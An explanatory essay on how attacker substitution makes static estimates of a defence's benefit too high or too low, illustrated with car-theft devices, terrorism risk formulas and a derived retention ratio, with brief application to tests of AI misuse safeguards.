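# How attacker substitution biases static estimates of defensive risk reduction

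## What a static risk estimate leaves out

A static estimate of a defence's benefit holds attackers' choices fixed. It assumes that past attackers will keep attacking the same targets, as often and by the same means, but will succeed less. Criminologists and counter-terrorism analysts have both found this assumption weak, because an attacker who meets a defence can go elsewhere. Some of the harm prevented in one place then occurs in another, so an estimate that covers only the defended place overstates the benefit to society.

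Steering locks on British cars are an early and well-documented case. From January 1971, manufacturers fitted every new car in Britain with a lock that blocks the steering column when the driver removes the ignition key. *Crime As Opportunity* (Mayhew, Clarke and colleagues, 1976), a study for the British Home Office, compared samples of stolen cars from London police records for 1969 and 1973. Cars up to three years old made up 20.9% of the sample in 1969 and 5.1% in 1973, although their share of the cars on the road had grown slightly. New commercial vehicles and motorcycles, which the scheme did not cover, showed no such fall, so the locks were the likely cause. A new car's risk of theft fell to about a third of its earlier level, while an older car's risk nearly doubled. *Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft* (Webb, 1994) reports that motor vehicle thefts nationwide were 42%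 higher in 1973 than in 1969.

The locks may still have prevented thefts. Car theft had been climbing since the early 1960s, and Mayhew and colleagues attributed only part of the increased risk for older cars to thieves who had turned away from new ones. But the drop from 20.9% to 5.1% is very weak evidence of how the locks affected total thefts, because it could have occurred whether they prevented a great many thefts or mostly shifted them to people with older cars.

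West Germany's rules, by contrast, applied to new vehicles from July 1961 and to all cars already on the road by the end of June 1962, so car thieves had no stock of cars without locks to fall back on. Thefts of motor vehicles in 1963 were 20% below the 1960 figure, according to Webb, and the rate per registered vehicle fell steadily for about six years. Even here, the result depends on which years are counted. Mopeds and motorcycles, which a thief can wheel or lift away with the lock on, had grown to 70% of all vehicle thefts by 1980, and it is unclear how much of that growth came from thwarted car thieves.

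### The formula and the term that stays fixed

Many formal estimates of terrorism risk start from one formula:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

*Estimating Terrorism Risk* (2005), a monograph from the American research organisation RAND on dividing federal security grants among cities, defines the three terms precisely. Threat is the probability that somebody attacks a particular target in a particular way during a stated period. Vulnerability is the probability that the attack does damage if it happens. Consequence is the expected damage if the attack succeeds. The product of the three is the expected loss over the period.

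Suppose a fuel depot faces a 10% chance of an arson attack in any year, half of such attacks would succeed, and a successful one would cost $10 million. The risk is 0.10 × 0.5 × $10 million, or $500,000 a year. The owner puts up a fence, and trials suggest that only one attack in five would now succeed. Vulnerability falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and risk falls to $200,000 a year, so the fence's estimated benefit is $300,000 a year.

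The arithmetic is correct, but it leaves the 10% unchanged. Defences usually enter the formula this way. RAND lists surveillance, detection and target hardening as ways to reduce vulnerability, and associates the threat term with intelligence work and action against attackers. An analyst who takes the scheme literally changes one factor and leaves the other two as they were. RAND warned, however, that terrorists might respond to new protection in New York by choosing less-protected areas, and it left the relation between security spending and risk reduction to later research.

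Using the same threat estimate before and after adding a defence is sound when the source of harm does not respond to the defence. Strengthening a bridge does not change how often earthquakes occur, and a better seal on one pump does not make the pump beside it fail. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, distinguish such hazards, including tornadoes that strike at random, from attackers who use the defender's spending to decide where to strike. With these attackers, the threat term in the formula depends on the vulnerability term, both at the defended target and at every alternative to it. Because an arsonist can see the fence around one depot, lowering that depot's vulnerability may change the threat to all of them.

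### Substitution and its opposites

Substitution is an attacker's move to something else because of a defence. Criminologists call it displacement. *Reducing criminal opportunity* (Morgan, Shaw and colleagues, 2016), a Home Office study of vehicle security, lists five forms: a crime can move to another location, time or target, and the offender can change tactics or take up a different type of crime. Separating a change of method from a change of tool helps in a risk model, because a defender may be able to restrict the tool. A change in the type of crime usually changes both the target and the method. The table also has a row for new offenders, whom the five forms leave out.

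| Form | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The victim or object | Thieves take older cars that have no steering lock |
| Method | The way of attacking | Thieves who can no longer hot-wire a car break into the house for its keys |
| Place | The location | Thieves move from a car park with cameras to one without |
| Time | The hour or season | Burglars wait until the guard goes home |
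| Tool | The equipment | A thief buys a device that defeats an electronic lock |
| Replacement | The offender | A newcomer takes over the corner of an arrested drug dealer |

Replacement differs from the other kinds of substitution because no attacker moves; the opportunity stays open and someone else takes it. A study that followed only an arrested drug dealer would show a complete success, even if another dealer had taken over the same sales.

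One defence can cause several kinds of substitution at once. Mayhew and colleagues imagine a wealthy suburb where many owners install burglar alarms. Some burglars may learn to disable the alarms, while others move on to houses without them. The new crime can also be less or more serious than the old one. Morgan and colleagues conclude that electronic immobilisers, which stop an engine from starting without its key, deterred all but the most committed car thieves, but some of those who remained turned to burglary and robbery to get the keys. A count of stolen cars would record each of those cases as one theft, the same as a car taken from the street without a burglary or robbery.

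Two other responses work in the defender's favour. The first is deterrence, which here means that an attacker gives up the attempt and does not replace it with another. The attacker may fear punishment or simply find the attempt too inconvenient. When West Germany made motorcyclists wear helmets, a thief had to bring a helmet to ride off without attracting attention. Motorcycle thefts fell by around 100,000 within six years. Morgan and colleagues, who recount the case, note some signs of a shift to cars and possibly to bicycles, but it was too small to cancel the gain.

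A static estimate also leaves out diffusion of benefits, a fall in harm at undefended targets caused by a defence nearby. Cameras in one car park may keep thieves away from the one next door too, perhaps because the thieves have given up on the area or do not know where the cameras' coverage ends.

LoJack, a tracking device for stolen cars, has produced evidence of both diffusion and displacement. The economists Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt found that it seemed to reduce thefts in the United States even when fewer than 2% of cars carried it. Morgan and colleagues accept the finding with qualifications, and relay the explanation that a thief who steals hundreds of cars a year, or a workshop that strips them for parts, will sooner or later come across a car with a tracker, so stealing any car becomes riskier. In Mexico the device was introduced with much publicity on one particular model, so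 thieves had a good idea which cars to avoid. Thefts of that model fell in the state where it carried the tracker and rose in neighbouring states where it did not.

### Local effect and net effect

The local effect of a defence is the fall in harm at the defended target, place or system. The net effect is the fall in harm summed over everything the attackers could turn to. Substitution makes the net effect smaller than the local one, and diffusion of benefits makes it larger. The two effects are equal if every attacker who leaves the defended target gives up and nothing changes elsewhere.

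Suppose that a second fuel depot, with the same contents but no fence, stands across the river from the first, and that everyone who would have attacked the first now attacks the second. Expected losses at the first depot fall by the full $500,000 a year, which is more than the $300,000 in the static estimate because nobody tries to get past the fence. Expected losses at the second depot rise by $500,000, so the net reduction is zero, even though the first owner's records seem to show the fence working better than the trials predicted. Good local results after a defence goes in are therefore weak evidence that the static estimate was right, because they can be caused by the same substitution that makes it wrong.

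Displacement and diffusion cover only changes that the defence caused, and that cause can be hard to establish. Morgan and colleagues use "switching" for changes in criminal behaviour that have some other cause. Thefts of mobile phones rose sharply in the late 1990s while thefts of other goods, such as car stereos, fell. Someone evaluating better-protected stereos could have read this as displacement, but phones had gone from rare to common in the same decade and would have attracted thieves anyway. When crime is falling everywhere, an evaluator can just as easily mistake a fall in a neighbouring area for diffusion.

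Morgan and colleagues point out that most studies of displacement have searched only nearby places, and few have checked whether offenders moved to another time or another type of crime. A published "net" figure therefore often accounts only for displacement to the places the researchers checked.

### How the problem reached official risk analysis

The US government faced this problem when it assessed the risk of bioterrorism. A 2004 presidential directive called for regular assessments of the biological weapons threat, and the Department of Homeland Security produced the first in 2006. It ranked 28 pathogens and toxins by the number of deaths expected from their deliberate release. The department then asked the National Research Council, which advised the government on behalf of the US national academies, to review the method, and the council published its review in 2008.

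The 2006 assessment centred on an event tree, a diagram that splits a possible attack into successive steps. Each step branches into possible next events, and each branch has a probability. Multiplying the probabilities along one path gives the probability of that scenario, and multiplying again by the deaths it would cause gives its contribution to the total risk. The department took the technique from the safety analysis of nuclear reactors, where the branches stand for events such as a valve sticking. The department's tree had 17 stages. Some were matters of chance or police work, such as whether the authorities intercept the material in transit. Others were the terrorists' decisions about which of eight kinds of target to attack, which agent to use, and how to produce and spread it. The assessment treated both as random events, with probabilities that came from a panel of experts.

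*Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006*, a chapter of the National Research Council's review, gives an example of how this affects the results. If a discovery completely changed what scientists believe about how effective an agent is, the assessment would revise the number of deaths but not the probability that terrorists choose that agent. Similarly, if the government stockpiled a vaccine against anthrax, the tree would record fewer deaths from an anthrax attack, but terrorists would be no less likely to choose anthrax and no more likely to choose another agent. The estimate of the vaccine's benefit would therefore be static in the sense used here, even though the model has millions of possible paths.

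The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* says that event trees alone are insufficient for modelling terrorism, because terrorists respond to the defences they observe and expect. They may pick a less protected target or change the form of the attack, for instance from hijacking an aircraft to bombing it. The council's committee therefore said that the probability of an attacker's choice should be an output of the analysis rather than an input. It proposed models in which the attacker sees the defences and then picks the most damaging option left, and it advised the department not to base decisions on the 2006 assessment until the department had corrected the faults.

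It is unclear how far this verdict can be relied on. Besides the static probabilities, the National Research Council found plain mathematical errors and complained that the department had rescaled its results so that nobody could recover the actual risks. The department had its own objections to the review, and Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defended the use of expert probabilities, provided that analysts reassess them after each new defence. The Council judged the ranking of agents likely to be skewed, but by an amount that nobody could assess.

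The same question now arises for artificial intelligence. Developers use tests of their safeguards against misuse to support safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. These tests can measure how often a model's refusals and filters stop a would-be attacker, but not whether the attacker then gives up or switches to another model.

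## Calculating the difference between local and net effect

To calculate the net effect from a test result, an analyst needs to know how many attackers move to an alternative, how many give up, and how much harm those who move do. With even rough values for these quantities, the analyst can calculate the bias in a static estimate.

### Deriving the retention ratio

Suppose that attackers make N attempts a year on one target. Each attempt succeeds with probability p₀ and each success causes harm C, so the expected harm is Np₀C. A defence lowers the probability of success to p₁. If the number of attempts stays the same, the benefit is

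N(p₀ − p₁)C

This is the test-based static estimate. *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* (Mueller and Stewart, 2014) uses a similar calculation with four variables: the consequences of a successful attack, its likelihood, how much a security measure reduces the risk, and the measure's cost. Models of AI misuse have the same structure. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the number of attackers by their attempts per year, the probability of success and the damage per success. It suggests representing an AI developer's safeguards by adding a factor for the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access to the model's capabilities. This factor does not account for attackers switching to another model.

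Now let a share s of the attempts move to an alternative, where each succeeds with probability q and causes harm H. Attackers abandon a further share d altogether, and the remaining 1 − s − d continue against the defended target. Harm afterwards is

N(1 − s − d)p₁C + NsqH

Subtracting this from the original Np₀C gives the net effect:

N(p₀ − p₁)C + N(s + d)p₁C − NsqH

The result is the static estimate with two corrections. The static estimate assumed that some of the attackers who left would still get past the defence, so N(s + d)p₁C adds back the harm they no longer do there. The last term subtracts the harm that the movers do elsewhere. Dividing everything by the static estimate gives the retention ratio:

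retention ratio = 1 + ((s + d)p₁C − sqH) / ((p₀ − p₁)C)

N no longer appears, which is convenient because it is often among the hardest inputs to find. Murray and colleagues complain that data on the number of cyber attackers and their attempts are sparse, since attackers do not publish them.

The following values serve as a running example. They are invented, and harm is in arbitrary units.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
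|---|---|---|
| N | Attempts per year | 100 |
| p₀ | Chance of success before the defence | 0.5 |
| p₁ | Chance of success against the defence | 0.1 |
| s | Substitution share | 0.4 |
| d | Deterred share | 0.1 |
| q | Chance of success at the alternative | 0.4 |
| C | Harm per success at the defended target | 1 |
| H | Harm per success at the alternative | 1 |

Before the defence, 100 attempts cause 50 units of harm. The static estimate expects 10 units afterwards, a reduction of 40. But only 50 attempts still go to the defended target, where they cause 5 units, and the 40 that move cause 16. Total harm afterwards is 21 units, so the net effect is a reduction of 29 and the retention ratio is 29/40, or 0.725. The two fuel depots described earlier are the extreme case, where the ratio is zero because everyone moves (s = 1) to a target that is as easy to attack and as damaging as the first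 was before the defence.

### When the static estimate is too high or too low

The static estimate of risk reduction is too high exactly when sqH is greater than (s + d)p₁C. In the running example, attackers who switch targets do 16 units of harm elsewhere, while the static estimate wrongly includes 5 units of harm from attackers who have left the original target.

If no attackers give up, s appears on both sides and cancels. The static estimate is then too high whenever qH exceeds p₁C, that is, whenever an average attempt at the alternative does more harm than one at the defended target. The number of attackers who move affects the size of the bias but not its direction. qH should usually be larger, since attackers tend to move to where their prospects are better. But attackers' gains can differ from society's losses, so it is worth checking which value is larger.

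Deterrence has the opposite effect. In the running example, an attempt on the alternative target does four times as much harm as one on the defended target, so the static estimate is too low only if more than three attackers give up for each one who moves. If 10% of attackers move (s = 0.1) and 40% give up (d = 0.4), those who stay do 5 units of harm and those who move do 4. The net effect is a reduction of 41 units, slightly more than the static estimate of 40.

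The two errors are not equally large. If every attacker gave up, the net effect would be 50 and the retention ratio 1.25, and it can go no higher (the general limit is p₀/(p₀ − p₁), as long as the defence causes no diffusion of benefits). A strong defence gains little from deterrence, because the static estimate already assumes that it would have stopped most of the attempts. There is no such limit in the other direction. With H = 2, the movers do 32 units of harm, the net effect is 13 and the ratio is 0.325. The defence does no good at all when

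sqH = (p₀ − (1 − s − d)p₁)C

which here means an H of about 2.8. Above that, the defence raises total harm, even though harm at the defended target has fallen from 50 to 5.

John, Dillon and colleagues (2022), in *A Framework for Estimating the Value of Deterrence*, work through a case in which the static estimate is too low. An airport considers adding sniffer dogs at its passenger checkpoints. Without them, the chance of an attempted bombing in the next year is 5%, as is the chance of a firearm attack, and the checkpoints stop 70% of either kind. The dogs raise this to 90% for bombs and 80% for firearms. All these numbers are notional. If the terrorists' choices stay the same, expected losses fall from $44.3 million to $18.8 million, a benefit of $25.5 million. In the full example the chance of an attempted bombing also falls to 1% and that of a firearm attack to 4%, so the benefit is $35.7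 million and the retention ratio is 1.4. (The text describes a shift towards firearms, but the probabilities contain none.)

Suppose, with the same figures, that the would-be bombers do not give up. Firearm attacks stay at 5% apart from any substitution, and the four percentage points that bombing loses all shift to other attacks. If they become firearm attacks at the same checkpoints, the benefit is $27.7 million. That is still above the static estimate, because the dogs help against firearms too and a firearm attack does less damage on average. If the same share instead becomes bombings at a second airport, identical but without dogs, the benefit is $8.3 million, about a third of the static estimate.

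Adding a separate figure for deterrence to a static estimate counts some attacks twice, once as deterred and once as intercepted. John and colleagues calculate that the change in the terrorists' choices would be worth $28.2 million if the checkpoints got no better at stopping attacks. Adding the $25.5 million for better checkpoints gives $53.7 million, which is more than the entire expected loss.

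### Test results and before-and-after counts

In the running example, harm at the target falls from 50 to 5, so the owner's before-and-after count gives a local effect of 45, not 40. This is higher than the test-based estimate because, as at the fenced fuel depot, some of the attackers who left would have got past the defence.

Of those 45 units, 16 turn up at the alternative. The reappearance share m is therefore 16/45, or 0.36. In general,

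m = sqH / ((p₀ − (1 − s − d)p₁)C)

and the net effect is the local effect multiplied by 1 − m. Here that is 45 × 0.64, or 29, the same answer as before. The test-based estimate needs a discount of 27.5% to reach it and the before-and-after count needs one of 36%.

Field studies of crime generally produce something close to m. Guerette (2009), in *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion*, a guide for American police, gives a hypothetical case in which crimes fall from 200 to 100 in the target area and rise from 100 to 150 in a neighbouring area. The rise offsets half of the local fall, so m is 0.5 and the net effect is 50 fewer crimes.

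Real evaluations have to allow for trends that would have occurred anyway. A common tool for this is the weighted displacement quotient, which *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement* (Cahill, 2011) applies to public housing redevelopment. The evaluator divides crime in the neighbouring area by crime in a control area and calculates how much that ratio changed. Dividing that change by the corresponding change for the target area gives the quotient. Negative values indicate displacement and positive values indicate diffusion of benefits. If every crime does the same harm, m is the quotient with its sign reversed.

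Guerette illustrates the method with a policing project in Lancashire, England. Crimes fell from 207 to 110 in the target area and from 178 to 157 in the surrounding area, while they rose from 308 to 318 in the control area. The guide prints a quotient of 0.411, but these counts give 0.26. Both values are positive, so m is negative, which means the surrounding area benefited too. After adjustment for the control area, the project prevented about 131 crimes, about 104 of them in the target area.

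Using a quotient like this in a risk model requires caution. The criminologists Kate Bowers and Shane Johnson designed it to detect displacement or diffusion, and Cahill stresses that it does not measure the absolute size of either. It can also swing widely when the local effect is small, because that effect is the denominator. Finally, it is based on the number of crimes rather than the harm they cause. If H were 2 in the running example, there would still be 16 successes at the alternative and m would still be 0.36, but the share of harm that reappeared would be 0.71.

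An analyst who has a test result but no field data may want to borrow m from a published study. Reducing the test-based estimate of 40 by an m of 0.36 gives 25.8, which is 11% below the true net effect of 29. The error is small because the defence is strong, which keeps the test-based estimate close to the local effect. For a weak defence, the error can be severe. If p₁ is 0.4 instead of 0.1 and everything else is unchanged, the test-based estimate is only 10, but half the attempts still go elsewhere or are given up, so the local effect is 30. The attackers who move do 16 units of harm, so the net effect is 14 and m is 0.53. Multiplying 10 by 0.47 gives 4.7, a third of the true net effect. A dummy burglar alarm would be a more extreme case, since it stops nobody in a test but may send some burglars next door and persuade others to stay at home.

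The substitution share, s, is also easy to mistake for m. Interviews with offenders might show that 40% of them moved to another target, which is evidence about s, while m comes from crime counts. The two are equal if the defence is perfect and an attempt on the alternative target does as much harm as an attempt on the original did before it was defended, but otherwise they usually differ.

The gap between 45 and 29 can also make a defence worth buying for its owner but not for society. Suppose the defence costs the equivalent of 35 units of harm. The owner gains 10 by buying it, but society loses 6, because the neighbours suffer 16 more units of harm. In *The Adversarial Discount*, a theoretical paper on AI in cybersecurity, Bono (2026) argues that this leads organisations to overspend on private defences. Each one's investment redirects attackers to the others, so its private return exceeds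 the social return. He argues that organisations also underspend on pooling information about attacks, which would benefit everyone. He offers this argument as an extension of his formal model and does not derive it for a population of defenders.

### Which inputs matter most

The table changes one input of the running example at a time.

| Change | Static estimate (test-based) | Net effect | Retention ratio |
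|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 29 | 0.725 |
| d doubled to 0.2 | 40 | 30 | 0.75 |
| s doubled to 0.8 | 40 | 17 | 0.425 |
| q doubled to 0.8 | 40 | 13 | 0.325 |
| H doubled to 2 | 40 | 13 | 0.325 |
| p₁ halved to 0.05 | 45 | 31.5 | 0.70 |

The share of attackers who are deterred hardly matters, because an attacker who gives up would probably have failed. An analyst with little time should spend it finding out how many attackers would switch to the alternative, how often they would succeed there and how much harm they would do. The success rate q and the harm H enter the calculation only as a product, so doubling either has the same effect.

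In the last row, halving the success rate against the defence adds 5 units to the static estimate but only 2.5 to the net effect, so anyone who relies on tests would overestimate the improvement. Even a perfect defence, with a static estimate of 50, would have a net effect of 34, because the 16 units of harm at the alternative would remain. These figures assume that s stays at 0.4, but a better defence would probably drive more attackers away.

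The harm ratio H/C can outweigh the substitution share because s is a fraction and cannot exceed 1, while H/C has no upper limit. If the 10% who give up still do so and all the other attackers move to an equally harmful alternative, the net effect is 14. If only 10% of attackers move, but to something ten times as harmful, the net effect is 2. A study that finds a substitution share of only 10% therefore doesn't show by itself that the net effect is large.

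The ratio can also be below 1. Criminologists call displacement benign when the new crime is less harmful than the old one, such as petty theft in place of robbery, and malign when it is more harmful. Guerette also counts displacement as benign if it spreads the same crimes over more victims rather than a few repeat victims, or moves them away from children and the elderly.

Bono expects a similar pattern among determined cyber attackers, such as states that target infrastructure. Complex attacks are easier to detect when a defender can connect warning signs from many systems. Attackers with a great deal to gain then fall back on simpler, less potent methods instead of giving up. If all 100 attempts in the running example moved to an alternative with a quarter of the harm, the net effect would be 40, the same as the static estimate, so complete substitution would cause no bias in this case.

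The difference in harm between the attacker's first choice and the alternative depends on how evenly the targets are valued. *Risk analysis beyond vulnerability and resilience* (2019) assumes an attacker who always takes the most valuable undefended target. In its data on property losses, that is New York, where an attack would cause $413 million in damage. This is far more than in any other city, so protecting New York alone reduces the damage a lot. When targets are valued by air departures, the top one stands out less. Protecting it achieves less because the attacker moves to another that is nearly as valuable.

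### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the alternative can absorb everyone who moves, but easy targets may run out or their owners may start to defend them, in which case q falls as more attackers arrive. The number of attempts may also change. An attacker who switches to a quicker method can make more attempts in a year, so one attempt given up at the defended target may become three elsewhere. Multiplying the movers' harm by the ratio of new attempts to old ones corrects for this. The formula also leaves out diffusion of benefits, which would have to be subtracted from the harm afterwards.

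The calculation also assumes that each attempt uses a single route, but some attackers can try several. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an intruder who can get into a computer network by tricking an employee or by exploiting a software flaw. If the chances of success are independent, the probability of getting in is one minus the probability that both routes fail. If the trick works 50% of the time and the flaw 40%, the intruder gets in 70% of the time. A defence that cuts the trick's success rate to 10% shows a fall of 40 percentage points in a test of that route, but the intruder still gets in 46% of the time, a fall of only 24 points. This difference arises even if nobody switches routes in response to the defence, because the other route was already available.

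The calculation also omits new entrants, since neither s nor d includes replacement. If a defence makes the target harder to attack, newcomers face the same low odds of success as everyone else, so 20 extra attempts in the running example would add 2 units of harm. Replacement matters much more when the defence removes offenders but leaves the opportunity unchanged. Entry can also fall. Murray and colleagues note that a higher chance of success may attract more attackers to a type of attack, and by the same logic a lower chance should deter some.

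Attackers also learn, so p₁ may rise after the test. In Bono's model, the more a defender has invested, the more an attacker gains from finding ways to weaken that investment. *A Graph-Based Stackelberg Security Game for Trustworthy 6G Disaggregated Architecture* (2026), a model of attacks on mobile networks, separates ordinary attackers from innovators. Better defences make the known routes less profitable, so fewer attackers find them worthwhile. But they also widen the gap in profit between the known routes and a new one, which gives the most capable attackers more reason to develop one. A single average for s or q would hide this difference between ordinary attackers and innovators.

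Attackers can also learn about their options before they strike. Brown and Cox imagine a terrorist who can attempt either attack A, with a 30% chance of success, or attack B, with a 60% chance. A success against an undefended target would kill a million people. The defender can protect heavily against one attack, which cuts its deaths to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts the deaths from either to 200,000. If the terrorist is sure to choose B, heavy protection against B saves an expected 540,000 lives and light protection against both saves 480,000. If the terrorist can instead find out in advance whether B would work, and tries A when it would not, heavy protection against B still saves 540,000 lives, but light protection against both saves 576,000 because it also reduces deaths from A. A defender who assumed that the terrorist would always choose B would therefore protect heavily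 against B and save fewer lives.

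## Judging whether attackers are likely to move

Analysts seldom have figures for s, d, q and H before a defence is deployed, but they can often judge whether a test-based static estimate will be too high or too low. The direction of the error depends mainly on how much attackers want a particular result, how close their next-best option is, whether they can see which targets have the defence, how many targets have it, and whether it removes attackers or only blocks them. Vehicle theft is a good test of these conditions because anti-theft devices have differed widely in visibility and coverage.

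### The goal and the next-best option

A teenager who wants a ride home takes whichever car is easiest to start, but a workshop that sells stolen parts for one model needs a car of that model. An engine immobiliser will probably make the teenager give up, which raises d. The workshop will look for another way to take the car or for an unprotected car of the same model, which raises s.

Dutch data fit this picture. The European Union made immobilisers compulsory in all new cars from October 1998, and manufacturers began fitting them as standard a few years earlier, at different dates for different models. Van Ours and Vollaard (2013), in *The Engine Immobilizer*, used those dates to compare cars of the same model with and without the device. They followed 24 models in the Netherlands from 1995 to 2008 and allowed for the age of the car and for national changes in theft from year to year. The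 device cut thefts of the cheapest classes of car by about half. For executive cars, which thieves had stolen about four times as often as city cars, the estimated fall was 15%, too small to distinguish from zero. (The paper reads its logarithmic coefficients directly as percentages, which overstates the falls; the figures here are converted.)

Similarly, in Britain, better security largely eliminated car thefts for joyriding and transport, but not thefts for resale or parts, according to *The great American car crime decline* (Farrell, 2025).

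A static estimate is too high when attackers are determined and also have a good alternative. Attackers who insist on one target and have no other way to reach their goal will stay and mostly fail, as the estimate assumes.

For Dutch car thieves, some alternatives were much harder than others. To take a new car, a thief now had to steal the key first or haul the car away on a truck. Van Ours and Vollaard cite anecdotal evidence that only a minority switched to such methods, and thieves took about ten years to find a way to reprogram the car's electronics. Stealing an older car without an immobiliser required no new skill. The researchers also looked for a shift to motorcycles and found that motorcycle theft had been falling since at least 1995. This is weak evidence against a shift, since motorcycle theft might have fallen faster without the immobiliser.

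In the United States, General Motors began fitting immobilisers to its most frequently stolen models in 1986. Farrell compares these with similar models from other American manufacturers. Between 1983–88 and 1992–95, yearly thefts per 1,000 new vehicles fell from 9.5 to 2.1 for the protected models but only from 4.5 to 4.3 for the others. As General Motors and Ford protected their cars, however, thieves seem to have turned to the nearest equivalents, made by Chrysler. Chrysler's theft rate rose to a peak in 1994, when its vehicles made up a quarter of all new vehicles stolen, up from 8.5% in 1985. Thefts of Hondas also rose but stayed at a lower rate, perhaps because thieves preferred powerful American cars and found the locks on Japanese ones awkward.

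### Visible and hidden protection

Economists usually hold that protection thieves can see diverts them to other victims, while hidden protection deters them. Collett-Schmitt's dissertation on burglar alarms, *Alarming Behavior*, credits Clotfelter (1978) with the idea that private precautions deter crime and Shavell (1991) with the idea that they divert it to other victims. Hui-Wen and Png (1994) pose the question in their title, *Private Security: Deterrent or Diversion?*

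Suppose that a stolen car is worth $5,000 to a thief, and that one car in ten has a device that makes it worthless to him. If he can see the device, he takes one of the other nine and still gets $5,000, so the device protects its owner by shifting the theft to a neighbour. If he cannot see the device, the average car is worth only $4,500 to him, and a thief who values his effort and risk at $4,700 gives up. Every owner then benefits, including those without the device. In *The Role of Private Action in Controlling Crime*, Cook and MacDonald (2011), like Bono, expect people to buy too much of the protection that displaces crime. People buy too little hidden protection, because most of the benefit goes to others.

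LoJack, a small radio transmitter for tracking stolen cars, has provided a test of both halves of the argument. It is hidden in one of many places in the car, and the police activate it after the owner reports a theft. American cars with LoJack have no sticker saying so. *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (Ayres and Levitt, 1998) studies its spread from Massachusetts in 1986 to 12 markets by 1994. According to *Lojack*, a set of lecture slides on the study, the data cover 57 cities with more than 250,000 people from 1981 to 1994, and include information on the local economy, policing and the age of the population. Five years after LoJack entered a city, only about 2% of cars had it.

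Ayres and Levitt found a sharp fall in car theft in central cities, a smaller one in the rest of the state, and no appreciable change in other crimes. The National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997) reports that every three trackers reduced thefts in central cities by one per year. It also reports that thefts fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles after LoJack arrived. These before-and-after figures cover a period when crime was changing fast, so they are much weaker evidence than the comparison across cities. That comparison is also imperfect, because the cities with LoJack had more car theft per resident than the average city in the sample, which left more room for a fall.

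A static estimate would miss nearly all of this benefit. Although a thief can still drive off, the tracker cuts the average loss from roughly $4,000 to $1,000 because the police recover the car sooner and in better condition. Ayres and Levitt calculate that this direct benefit to owners and insurers is less than a tenth of the total. If the static estimate counts only the direct benefit, the retention ratio is above 10. Even if trackers deterred every theft of the cars that have them, the ratio would reach only 1.33, because a tracker already saves three-quarters of the loss. The rest has to come from diffusion of benefits to cars without trackers.

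Trackers in 2% of cars can have such an effect because a single tracker may lead the police to a workshop. According to a calculation in the slides, if 3% of cars have trackers, a workshop that strips 50 stolen cars a year has a 78% chance of receiving at least one with a tracker, and a workshop that strips 100 has a 95% chance. At 2% coverage, the same calculation gives 64% and 87%.

Mexico's publicised version of LoJack tested the other half of the argument. Under an exclusive agreement, Ford installed the device free in certain new models. The scheme began with one minivan model in the state of Jalisco in 2001 and grew to nine models in four states. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, examined insurers' records of thefts from 1999 to 2004. He compared each group of cars with its own past and allowed for trends in each state. He could not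 simply use the other states as a control group, because thieves might have moved there.

Thefts of the protected cars fell by 48%, or 119 a year. In states without LoJack, thefts of the same models rose by 52%, or 22 a year, so the reappearance share m was 0.18. The increase was 156% in the nearest states, whose capitals lay within about 320 kilometres of the capital of a LoJack state. In states further away, the increase was not statistically clear. This pattern suggests that the thieves were supplying a parts market that needed those particular models.

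The direction of the shift fits the economists' argument, but its size suggests that visible protection also deters. More than four-fifths of the local fall in thefts was not offset by a rise among the closest substitutes, though thefts may have risen elsewhere. Gonzalez-Navarro's central estimate for other models in the states without LoJack is 42 more thefts a year (standard error 49), and adding those would triple m to 0.54. For other models in the LoJack states, it is 298 fewer thefts (standard error 236), which would mean that diffusion outweighed displacement. The figure of 0.18 is therefore a fairly good estimate of displacement to the closest substitutes, but a poor estimate of displacement to all alternatives together.

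The American and Mexican schemes also differed in ways other than visibility, including the range of cars covered and the kind of thief, as more than half of Mexican car thefts take place at gunpoint. Some evidence from within Mexico avoids this problem. After the first year, owners had to pay about $100 a year to keep the tracking service, and only 60% did. Thieves could not tell which owners had paid, and the fall in theft was almost as large in the second year (44%) as in the first (51%). Hidden protection should have this effect, although Gonzalez-Navarro notes that thieves may not have known that renewal was optional.

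Attackers can also guess at protection they can't see. A thief can't see an immobiliser from the pavement, but Dutch number plates indicate a car's age, and the thief might know that the Peugeot 205 never had the device as standard while its successor, the 206, did. Van Ours and Vollaard found less theft among cars built just before the device became standard than among older ones. Thieves may have mistaken these cars for protected ones, but the data include no earlier theft rate for them to compare against. Attackers can also learn whether a target is protected by trying it, as someone does when an AI model refuses a request.

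### How many targets have the defence

Low coverage may be enough when protection is hidden, but when attackers can see which targets are protected, it leaves them plenty of alternatives. The static estimate is therefore most likely to be too high in the early years of a gradual introduction of visible protection, as with steering locks in Britain.

*The engine immobiliser* (2016), the published version of the Dutch study, estimates that the device cut car theft by 40% after allowing for displacement. Farrell reports that the figure before that allowance was at least 60%. Displacement won't always remove a third of the benefit, as the 2013 version of the study shows. Its regression compares cars with and without an immobiliser to similar cars from before the device became standard. Theft was 37% lower for cars with an immobiliser and 30% higher for cars without one, although the increase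 is barely distinguishable from zero. The paper presents the fall for protected cars as the net effect, but the change in total thefts depends on how many cars are in each group.

Suppose that 100 cars would have been stolen without the device, and that 50 of them now have it. The device prevents about 18 of those thefts and adds about 15 thefts of older cars, so m is 0.8. If 90 of the 100 cars now have it, the device prevents about 33 thefts and adds 3, so m is only 0.09. The percentages would probably change as coverage grew, but there would be fewer older cars left to steal in any case.

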